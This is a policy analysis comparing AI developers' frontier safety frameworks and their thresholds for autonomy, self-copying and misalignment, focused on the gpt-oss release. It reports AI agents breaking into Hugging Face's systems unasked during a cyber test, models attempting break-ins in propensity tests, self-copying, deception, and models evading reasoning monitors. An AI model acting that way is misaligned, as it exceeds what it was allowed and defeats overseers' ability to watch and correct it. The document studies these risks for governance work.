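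In the 2025 paper, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, no longer mentions that decision and concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

### Each release raises the baseline

Judging a new model's risk against models people can already download can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum describes as "risk creep", because each open release makes the next one easier to justify.

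The strongest open models available for comparison improved while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. When SecureBio ran its tests, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found in further comparisons that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The apparent marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss had fallen within a short time because two other companies had published their models' weights. Later in 2025, Meta included gpt-oss-120b in the baseline for its assessment of Code World Model.

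Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise reach High or even "critical" capability by small steps. Their safeguard is the comparison with o3. OpenAI measures High in biology against the tools of 2021, so a model that reaches that level does not become acceptable to release just because several others reached it first.

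This is a good reply for OpenAI's own releases if OpenAI holds the threshold steady. But the threshold doesn't restrain a developer that considers only marginal risk, and that developer's models will be available whatever OpenAI does. A company in OpenAI's position could then argue that withholding its own model prevents little harm. That may be true of its model, but every developer can make the same argument.

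Wallace and colleagues expect the fixed threshold to become a real constraint, because even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Their study showed that OpenAI's own refusal training did not resist malicious fine-tuning. They call for training methods that do, and for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

### METR's review

OpenAI said in *Introducing gpt-oss* that outside experts had reviewed its fine-tuning methodology. The reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, had a much narrower task than deciding whether the model was safe to release.

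METR (2025) published an account of its review on 23 October. OpenAI's guidelines limited recommendations to better elicitation and additional tests. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and test transcripts. The transcripts came from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, because OpenAI had tried the method on that model first.

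METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In response to the urgent ones, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated models' performance, added training in finding protocol errors, and stated its assumptions about the attacker. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six and partly addressed the other.

METR says OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. METR doesn't explain the difference, which might be because the table leaves out the partly addressed recommendation. In the model card, OpenAI gives no separate figure for METR. It says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

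OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation that matters most for judging the release, which was METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decided through a holistic process that included test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether gpt-oss fell well short of High or only just below it. They also cannot check whether OpenAI applies the same standard to its next open model, and the reply to the rising-baseline objection depends on that consistency.

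The reviewers recommended, among other changes, dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests did not. This choice mattered because, without ProtocolQA, o3 would have beaten the expert baseline on every remaining test from the original four.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it did remove one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared an early draft of the paper with the published version and concerned OpenAI's response on the High criteria.

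METR also noted that the threat model was limited because OpenAI had not asked it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. Such actors might increase the model's dangerous capabilities deliberately or by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

In METR's example, the start-up intends no harm, and the danger comes from people who download its improved model and could never have produced it themselves. A state weapons programme may have enough resources that it has little need of gpt-oss, but this danger would remain. OpenAI's estimate of what one attacker could do with a seven-figure budget does not cover what a chain of legitimate developers might add over several years.

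### Self-improvement, tested without fine-tuning

As METR reported, OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments covered two of the three tracked categories. OpenAI tested only the unmodified model in the third, AI self-improvement. A model would rate High in that category if it were equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024.

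The model card gives results on three benchmarks:

- **SWE-bench Verified** asks a model to fix reported problems in real software. All the models OpenAI compared did about equally well.
- **OpenAI PRs** asks a model to reproduce changes that OpenAI's staff made to the company's own code. The gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini.
- **PaperBench** asks a model to replicate published AI research from scratch. OpenAI used ten papers from the full set of 20.

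OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had the highest scores across the benchmarks, and the company had already rated both below its High capability level. Wallace and colleagues name two further benchmarks, one based on freelance software jobs and one on interview questions for OpenAI research engineers. They also say OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss that did not refuse requests.

OpenAI left self-improvement out of the malicious fine-tuning because it thought gpt-oss was not close to High capability in that area and that a moderate amount of extra training was unlikely to change this. It had already trained the model on many software and research problems, so it expected the ordinary tests to bring out most of the model's ability.

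The cybersecurity results give OpenAI's expectation some support. Like AI research, those tasks required the model to work through long problems with software tools, and the extra training barely helped. But OpenAI did not test its expectation directly by fine-tuning the model for AI research. Skipping that fine-tuning was reasonable for a model that OpenAI judged to be far from the High threshold, but it would be harder to defend for a model closer to it.

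OpenAI tested gpt-oss for self-improvement, which gave its assessment a limited autonomy criterion that Meta's 2025 framework lacked. OpenAI defined the High level by how much a model would help OpenAI's researchers. The benchmarks measured whether the model could finish assigned work, not whether it would copy itself, acquire resources or keep working after someone told it to stop.

### What the model card reports about misaligned behaviour

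OpenAI reports no test of deception or deceptive alignment in the gpt-oss card, though a few of the other behavioural tests in the card are closely related.

One group of tests measured whether the model follows the instructions of the company running it when a user tries to override them. gpt-oss-120b resisted attempts to extract its system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions, in 83% of tests, compared with 99% for o4-mini. It resisted attempts to hijack its output in 78%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. These are weaknesses in control, but a person was trying to make the model disobey in each case, so the tests did not measure what it does when everyone involved wants it to behave.

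OpenAI also measured how often the model gives false answers. On questions about public facts about people, gpt-oss-120b answered wrongly 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributes the difference to smaller models knowing less about the world. The test measures errors and cannot show whether a model ever misleads someone on purpose.

The passage most relevant to misalignment concerns the gpt-oss models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI did not train this reasoning to look acceptable, because it wanted developers who use the models to be able to monitor it. OpenAI had found that reading a model's reasoning helps people detect misbehaviour, but that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway.

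OpenAI had considered that a model might misbehave and conceal it, and made a design choice that would help others notice. This was a useful precaution for an open release, but it relies on whoever runs a copy to check the model's reasoning, and some will not. OpenAI did not report how often reading gpt-oss's reasoning revealed misbehavior, or set a rate that would have stopped the release.

Meta found a low rate of undesirable behaviour in gpt-oss-120b when it compared the model with Code World Model. This is mildly reassuring, but gpt-oss was already public by then.

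The malicious fine-tuning experiments could not easily have shown how gpt-oss behaves by default, because they deliberately changed its behaviour. The other tests mostly checked whether the model finished a task or gave an acceptable answer. If gpt-oss had finished its programming tasks but occasionally copied itself to a rented server, like the hypothetical model that Meta's rule would have rated moderate, OpenAI's software benchmarks would have counted those runs as successes unless someone noticed the copying in the records.

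## Was the gap specific to open-weight developers?

The gap was only partly specific to open-weight developers. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose strongest models were closed, each had a threshold for models that could speed up or automate AI research. None of them had an equally firm rule for models that deceive people or exceed their instructions. Developers that published weights varied more. Microsoft had an autonomy threshold and xAI had a limit on dishonesty. Meta had neither, and Mistral AI and the main Chinese companies had not published a framework.

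A policy can list a danger as a topic under study, which commits the company only to research. A binding threshold goes further by setting out in advance what the company must do when a model reaches it. Even a binding threshold is the company's own rule. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group recommends a decision, and the company's leaders can reject it.

### OpenAI's thresholds in 2025

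OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) applied to both open and closed models. It listed releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment, and it said evaluators should fine-tune a model during testing if OpenAI planned to publish it.

OpenAI used five criteria to choose its three tracked categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). Four closely match Meta's, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence in a footnote. The fifth, which OpenAI added, is that the risk must be measurable, meaning that tests can closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI judged that self-improvement met all five because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe and irreversible consequences. Meta therefore could have included automated AI research without abandoning its own criteria.

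The High threshold for self-improvement, which gpt-oss did not reach, required strong security controls. For a closed model, that means protecting the weights against theft. That requirement would be hard to reconcile with an open release, because anyone can then download the weights.

OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could fully automate AI research. It gave two signs of this: a research agent better than human scientists, or improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 arriving five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

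OpenAI downgraded self-copying in its policy in April 2025. The previous version had a tracked category called Model Autonomy, which covered self-improvement, long independent tasks and self-copying. Of these three, OpenAI kept only self-improvement as a tracked category. It moved the other two to a new list of "research categories" because it considered their threat models not yet mature enough. About ten weeks earlier, Meta had adopted a framework that left self-copying out.

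Four of the five research categories concern a model's own conduct. The other covers nuclear and radiological weapons.

| Research category | What it covers | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyber attack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category |
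| Sandbagging | Behaving differently in tests than in real conditions, which makes the results misleading | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Make it a tracked category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models or sabotaging safeguards | Require safeguards that withstand the behaviour if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category |

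The responses to long-range autonomy and to undermining safeguards apply only to models already rated High or Critical in another category. Since OpenAI placed gpt-oss below High in all three tracked categories, neither response applied to it. The response to self-copying is to amend the policy. If OpenAI had found that gpt-oss sometimes rented a server and copied itself there, the framework would have given OpenAI a reason to create a new threshold, but no existing threshold would have blocked the release.

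Misalignment also appears in the framework as a way for a tracked danger to cause harm. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against a malicious user and against a misaligned model that causes the harm by itself. For the misaligned model, it lists five claims that could support deployment:

- The model lacks the ability to carry out the harm autonomously.
- It applies human values in new situations and has shown very little sign of deception or scheming.
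- It reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems watch its actions and can stop them.
- Its permissions and technical environment prevent it from doing damage.

OpenAI no longer controls the last two once it publishes the weights. The others describe the model itself, so they could still support an open release, at least until someone fine-tunes the model.

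*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written soon after the revision, considered this treatment of misalignment much better than the single sentence in the old policy. It also pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI required before large-scale internal use of a model rated High. A High rating in self-improvement required only the security controls, even though OpenAI wrote that self-improvement could create problems for human control. The critique's broader complaint was that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that safeguards worked, which left the framework with little force as a commitment. That complaint seems right for misalignment, since "sufficiently minimal" signs of scheming could mean almost any rate.

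OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its own requirements in an area if another company released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. The safeguards required for a model with High capability in biology can therefore change, even though the baseline for that level is fixed.

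### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has kept its Claude models closed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with required safeguards. In those versions, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

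Version 2.2, which Anthropic adopted on 14 May 2025, kept that structure. Its thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and AI research. A model reached the lower research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to strengthen its security and write a case that identified the risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. This linked autonomy to misalignment more firmly than OpenAI had.

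Anthropic assessed models for cyber attack risk but had not set a formal threshold, so its policy in this area was weaker than Meta's.

Anthropic replaced much of this in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. The current version, 3.4, relies on a published safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review. METR has reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, as well as a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can therefore examine Anthropic's reasoning on autonomy and misalignment in more detail than in 2025, but the company's commitment to pausing is weaker.

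Google DeepMind directly addressed misalignment the day after Meta adopted its framework. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises a policy of 4 February 2025 that set "Critical Capability Levels" for both misuse and deceptive alignment. The levels for deceptive alignment described a model that understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Google DeepMind's main response was to automatically monitor the model's written reasoning. It offered less for a model that could also deceive this monitoring, and treated that case as a research problem.

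These levels measured what a model could do rather than what it tended to do. That is a sensible precaution if nobody can reliably measure a model's intentions, but a model that constantly tried to evade oversight and was bad at it would not reach any of the levels.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, still described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Its provisions for automated AI research were firmer and included a safety review when a model reached the relevant levels. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that critical levels identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels. The current version, 3.1, classes stealth and situational awareness as a tracked level, while AI research has critical ones. Situational awareness here includes a model's ability to recognise that people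 are testing it.

The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the tracked levels an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts many open-weight models. Nobody had asked for the attack, so it was a case of misalignment, not misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

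In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed on 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise that framework. It had already begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the model.

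OpenAI applied the stricter approach to Astra, a closed model that it rated Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that safeguards for such a model must cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, during development as well as after release. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at this level until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and then judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

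Part of the evidence came from a propensity test in which OpenAI added tempting targets to the security systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It counted how often a model tried to break into those targets instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model run without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

The gpt-oss assessment lacked this kind of measurement. The result is encouraging, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi's newsletter analysis of a later system card, describes Astra as highly aware of being evaluated. OpenAI also refers to stronger alignment thresholds for training without stating them, so outsiders cannot tell what rate of attempted break-ins would have delayed the release.

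By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. OpenAI had also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first external release of a model it had rated High in self-improvement. The system card, as Zvi quotes it, still used the High and Critical thresholds and the same three categories as in 2025. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and checked the model's alignment before release, although in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi doubts that the precautions would be enough if a model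 were seriously misaligned.

The developer of an open-weight model with the same rating could not rely on monitoring, so it would have to release the weights without that protection or withhold them.

OpenAI has two further policies on the subject, neither of which sets a firm limit on misaligned behaviour. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, includes three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the middle tier if it performs about as well as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. In September it published six reports of unexpected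 or concerning behaviour along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which governs what OpenAI investigates and discloses about its models.

### Companies that also publish weights

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models. Its company-wide policy covered autonomy and deception in 2025, but its testing of Gemma was narrower. Its 2024 report on Gemma 2 included tests of whether the model could copy itself to other machines and acquire resources. The corresponding part of the March 2025 report on Gemma 3 covered only knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. A developer can therefore have a policy on autonomy and still publish an open model with results only for misuse.

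The omission is partly defensible because Gemma models are smaller and weaker than Google's closed Gemini models, and a model that struggles with ordinary programming will not automate AI research. But low ability is weaker evidence about how a model tends to behave. A small model can still cheat on a task or ignore an instruction, and because people can build new products on open weights, this behavior may persist in systems that Google never tests.

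Microsoft's February 2025 framework tracked CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and "advanced autonomy", and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk. Microsoft first screens a model's general abilities, and assesses these risks in depth only if the model appears to be at the frontier. Its open Phi models are small, so Microsoft could release them without a detailed assessment of autonomy.

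xAI used a different type of rule. Its framework of August 2025 treated loss of control as a major risk alongside malicious use, and set a numerical limit on dishonesty: a model had to lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a benchmark that puts pressure on models to contradict what they otherwise appear to believe. A few days later xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, an older model. The limit is unusually clear, and it concerns what a model does by default, which most frameworks avoided. It is also very permissive. A model that lied in 45% of cases would pass, and MASK does not test whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown.

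NVIDIA, which publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, singled out the dangers of cyber attacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Greater autonomy could raise a model's risk score, but NVIDIA had no separate threshold for self-copying or automated research.

Several other developers had no published framework to assess, so they lacked a stated criterion for misuse as well as for autonomy. Besides Mistral AI and Z.AI, METR's December 2025 index had no framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, which publish some of the most capable open models. These companies may have tested their models privately, but outsiders had no stated rule to compare the results with.

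### A Chinese framework that covered loss of control

In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that publishes the weights of its Intern models, issued a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It is the clearest example of an open-weight developer addressing autonomy and misalignment. It covered AI research outside human control, self-copying and strategic deception, as well as cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation.

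The framework has a "yellow line", an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and closer control over deployment, and a "red line", where the risk is so serious that the developer should suspend development or deployment. A model that could copy itself under some test conditions might cross the yellow line. It would cross the red line if the evidence showed a realistic path to humans losing control.

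The laboratory also tested a range of open and closed models and published the results. No model crossed a red line or the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-copying or for deception and scheming. So by the summer of 2025 at least one group had turned these concerns into tests that it could run on open-weight models. It is harder to say how well the tests predicted models' behavior outside the laboratory.

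The example is also limited evidence about the industry, because Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute and its framework did not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other company. In 2026, however, Concordia AI and the commercial developer Z.AI adopted the framework's red lines in their open-weight guide.

### The policies side by side

The table gives the position in 2025, before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their policies.

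| Developer and date | Publishes weights? | Misuse domains | Autonomy criterion | Misalignment criterion | What follows if a model crosses a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Some models (gpt-oss) | Biology and chemistry, cyber | AI self-improvement; self-copying under study | No separate threshold; safeguards required at High in cyber | Safeguards at High; halt to development at Critical until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
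| Anthropic, May 2025 | No | CBRN; cyber under study | Automated AI research | No separate threshold; written case required at the research threshold | Stronger safeguards, or a pause if they are not ready |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Some models (Gemma) | CBRN, cyber, manipulation | Automated AI research | Ability to evade oversight, as an exploratory criterion | Mitigations and a safety review |
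| Meta, February 2025 | Yes (Llama) | Cyber, biology and chemistry | None | None | No release at high risk; halt to development at critical risk |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Some models (Phi) | CBRN, cyber | Advanced autonomy | None | Mitigation, or a pause if the risk remains too high |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Yes (Nemotron) | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, discrimination | A factor in the risk score | None | Detailed assessment and stronger controls |
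| xAI, August 2025 | Some older models (Grok) | Biology and chemistry, cyber | No threshold | Dishonesty in fewer than half of cases on MASK | Further safeguards before deployment |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Yes (Intern) | Cyber, biology and chemistry, manipulation | Uncontrolled AI research, self-copying | Strategic deception | Stronger safeguards at a yellow line; suspension at a red line |
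| Mistral AI, December 2025 | Yes | No published framework | None published | None published | Nothing stated in advance |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, December 2025 | Yes | No published framework | None published | None published | Nothing stated in advance |

In the table, whether a developer published weights does not predict very well whether its policy covered autonomy and misalignment. Meta and Microsoft published their policies in the same month, and both released open models, but only Microsoft's policy had an autonomy threshold. OpenAI used the same policy for its closed models and gpt-oss. Companies whose most advanced models were open tended to have narrower policies or none, but Shanghai AI Laboratory published weights and covered misuse, autonomy and misalignment.

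The difference is also smaller for misalignment than for autonomy. Closed developers' autonomy thresholds usually concerned whether a model could do AI research, so they would not have applied to a weaker model that sometimes deceived its users. Of the policies in the table, only xAI's set a numerical limit on how often a model may misbehave, and that limit was very high.

### What independent reviewers found

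In its December 2025 comparison, METR warns against treating the frameworks as interchangeable. NVIDIA and Cohere, a Canadian developer, emphasise risks in particular fields of use more than catastrophes. xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, rely more than most on benchmark scores. Outsiders can more easily check a rule based on a score, but the rule covers only what the benchmark measures.

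Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against their criteria for good risk management and found weaknesses in all of them, with scores between 8% and 35%. They calculated that a company combining the best feature of every framework would still score only about 52%. Closed developers' frameworks were therefore weak too, even where they covered more kinds of risk than Meta's.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a result that gives more support to the original suspicion. Its AI Safety Index of December 2025 graded eight companies on their safety practices as a whole, including their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three best grades, all in the C range. xAI, Z.AI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had all published the weights of some of their models, ranked below them.

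The index covers much more than thresholds for release, so a low grade does not show that a company ignored misalignment. OpenAI and Google also publish some weights, which makes it difficult to attribute the ranking to openness. No company received a grade above D in the part of the index on preparing to control much more capable AI.

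## Why were autonomy and misalignment criteria missing or weaker?

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Mistral AI had no autonomy criterion in 2025 because they had published no framework. That explanation doesn't apply to Meta, which wrote a framework but left autonomy out. OpenAI covered autonomy and misalignment only partly, setting a threshold for AI self-improvement but not for self-copying or deception.

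The companies have cited their rules for choosing which risks to cover and the weakness of their models. Other possible reasons are that an autonomy threshold would in effect forbid open release and that openness seemed to make little difference to the risk of loss of control. Commercial interest and leaders' beliefs may also have played a part.

### Rules that favour well-understood risks

In its 2025 framework, Meta wrote that starting from outcomes let it concentrate on cyber, chemical and biological risks instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks". OpenAI gave a similar reason ten weeks later, when it announced its revised Preparedness Framework. It described the tracked categories, which did not include self-copying, as established areas with "mature evaluations".

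Meta required a causal path to a catastrophe and a scenario it could simulate, and such rules exclude self-copying. For ransomware, analysts can study real attacks to learn the steps and roughly what the damage costs. Engineers can simulate a model renting a server and copying itself there, but they have no past disaster to show what the copies would do next.

Meta's criteria also made a slow loss of human control harder to cover, because they required harm that people would feel at once or could not remedy. In its 2026 framework, Meta acknowledged that some catastrophic harms might unfold gradually and not meet the criteria, and said other internal processes dealt with those.

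*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another analysis in Zvi's newsletter, objects that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. Deception fits such a policy poorly. Collman and colleagues point out that in mature fields of risk assessment, the system under test cannot actively subvert the test. A deceptive AI model might do so, and the better it hides its behaviour, the harder the risk is to measure. A rule that admits only measurable risks could therefore exclude deception when it is most serious.

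But OpenAI included self-improvement even though its rules were similar to Meta's and stricter. OpenAI started from capabilities that could lead to severe harm. Meta started from catastrophes, and wrote that this avoided "over-ascribing risk" to a model for having a particular capability. The ability to do AI research has many ordinary uses, and it is hard to name the single catastrophe it would cause. Meta's method was therefore a bigger obstacle to including this ability than the four criteria were.

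Meta's 2026 framework provides a better test because it kept the four criteria, with a change to "net new", and added loss of control. Meta did this by changing what counted as an outcome. For loss of control, it listed failures of control, such as losing the ability to monitor a model in operation, and no longer tried to name the final catastrophe. In a footnote, Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if a system stopped performing as intended.

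Meta could have made that assumption in February 2025. Its criteria made the omission easy to defend, but they didn't require it.

The immaturity of the science was still part of the reason. In 2026 Meta kept self-copying and escape from containment outside its binding thresholds because it considered the existing ways of evaluating them "too nascent". OpenAI had reached a similar view of self-copying a year earlier. Yet Google and Shanghai AI Laboratory had both tested models for self-copying before Meta's revision. Developers had no agreed way to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe from a test score. They had none in biology either, but OpenAI still judged gpt-oss's biological risk largely from benchmark scores. Developers therefore tolerated this uncertainty for some risks and not for others.

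### Models that seemed too weak

Meta also wrote that the theoretical risks "may not plausibly be presented by the technology we are actually building". OpenAI gave a similar reason for not fine-tuning gpt-oss for self-improvement.

A model's weak capabilities are a sensible reason to skip an expensive test, as OpenAI did, but a poor reason to leave out the criterion, because a threshold is most useful if the company writes it before any model reaches it. Meta accepted this reasoning for misuse. It said in its framework that the six cyber, chemical and biological outcomes did not reflect what its models could currently do, and that it had included them on the basis of threat modelling.

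Meta also allowed that its future models might be able to act alone. Its Cyber 1 scenario involves a model that runs a whole network intrusion without help. A model that can do this for a criminal has much of the ability it would need to do it unprompted. By listing only the criminal use, Meta implied that an unprompted intrusion was too unlikely or too speculative to include. The framework offers no evidence for this judgement about how models tend to behave.

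Meta noted that experts disagreed considerably about how AI capabilities would develop and how soon. A company that expected slow progress could reasonably have left autonomy for a later version. But in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy found the neglect of agents strange because experts were already predicting that agents would be a major trend that year. By July, Shanghai AI Laboratory had shown that self-copying and deception were no longer purely theoretical, at least in tests.

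### A threshold that would forbid release

If a developer's policy requires it to protect a model that can do the work of an AI researcher from theft and monitor the model's behaviour, it can do both while selling access to a closed model. It can do neither after publishing the weights, so a developer that wants to publish them could comply only by withholding them.

The same threshold therefore makes deployment more expensive for a closed developer but stops an open one from releasing its model. Most frontier policies rely on at least one safeguard that open release removes. METR found that 11 of them had provisions on securing model weights, while nine had capability thresholds. Meta's 2026 plans for loss of control include detecting dangerous behaviour during deployment and keeping models easy to monitor.

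An open-weight developer thus has an incentive to avoid such a threshold, although the threshold doesn't block any release until a model crosses it. The incentive alone doesn't show that it influenced anyone. Neither Meta's framework nor OpenAI's gives it as a reason for leaving anything out, and there is good evidence against it as a general explanation. Meta had already accepted vetoes for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Shanghai AI Laboratory all had autonomy thresholds and still published models.

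Blocking releases over autonomy might hurt a developer's business more than blocking them over biological weapons. A developer can try to filter hazardous biology out of the training data, and few customers would miss it. But it can't do the same with programming, planning and persistence at long tasks, because customers want those abilities. A release threshold based on a model's ability to do AI research would tend to block open models just as they became most useful.

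Risk creep also loosens a misuse limit that a company measures against existing models, but it would not loosen a fixed limit on self-copying. An open-weight developer could therefore accept Meta's misuse rules and still resist an autonomy rule, although no company in this account has said it reasoned this way.

The timing of Meta's revision fits the theory. When Meta added loss of control in April 2026, it also replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models in every domain, so loss of control entered the policy without an automatic ban on release.

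A more innocent explanation may be that Meta wrote rules allowing for monitoring and access controls because it could use them on its closed models. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta had spent the past year mixing open releases with proprietary ones.

### Whether openness affects loss of control

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He divided the possible harms from AI into those that the people running a system don't intend and those that a bad actor sets out to cause. The unintentional harms included bad health advice and the more futuristic worry that a model might copy itself or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment.

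As TIME reported, Zuckerberg argued that open models would be better at addressing unintentional harm, because more people can examine and improve a transparent system. For intentional harm, he expected governments and large companies to use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check.

About six months before Meta adopted its framework, its chief executive published a letter that divided AI harms into unintentional and intentional. He counted self-copying among the unintentional harms, which he said openness would reduce. The framework set thresholds only for harms he had classed as intentional. The letter may have influenced this choice, but the framework does not mention it or use its two categories.

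Meta later took a milder position in its 2026 framework, which says that cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes are more likely to come from adversarial use of a deployed model, whether closed or open. But it says loss of control "may occur with similar probability with any type of deployment", including use only inside Meta. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their analysis for similar reasons.

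There is a reasonable case for this view. A model inside a developer's own network may have access to its own weights, substantial computing power and the systems used to train its successors. It could escape control before anyone decides whether to publish it. A copy run by an ordinary user has fewer opportunities to do this.

But open release also removes monitoring and makes safety training easy to undo. Scrutiny may well uncover a fault sooner, as Zuckerberg expected, but the developer can't correct the copies already downloaded. These effects could cancel out, or one could outweigh the others. Meta's framework gives no evidence that the probabilities are similar.

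Even if openness makes no difference to the danger, that belief does not explain why Meta had no loss-of-control criterion in 2025. It is a reason to apply the same rule to open and closed models, not to omit the rule. The 2025 framework covered catastrophes from developing a model as well as from releasing it, so a danger that was equally likely in both settings would still have belonged in it. Meta also stated the belief in the same 2026 document that added loss of control.

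### Commercial interest and leaders' beliefs

Zuckerberg acknowledged in August 2026 that the chief executives of all frontier developers have extensive authority over model releases. Their opinions could therefore affect which risks their companies take seriously.

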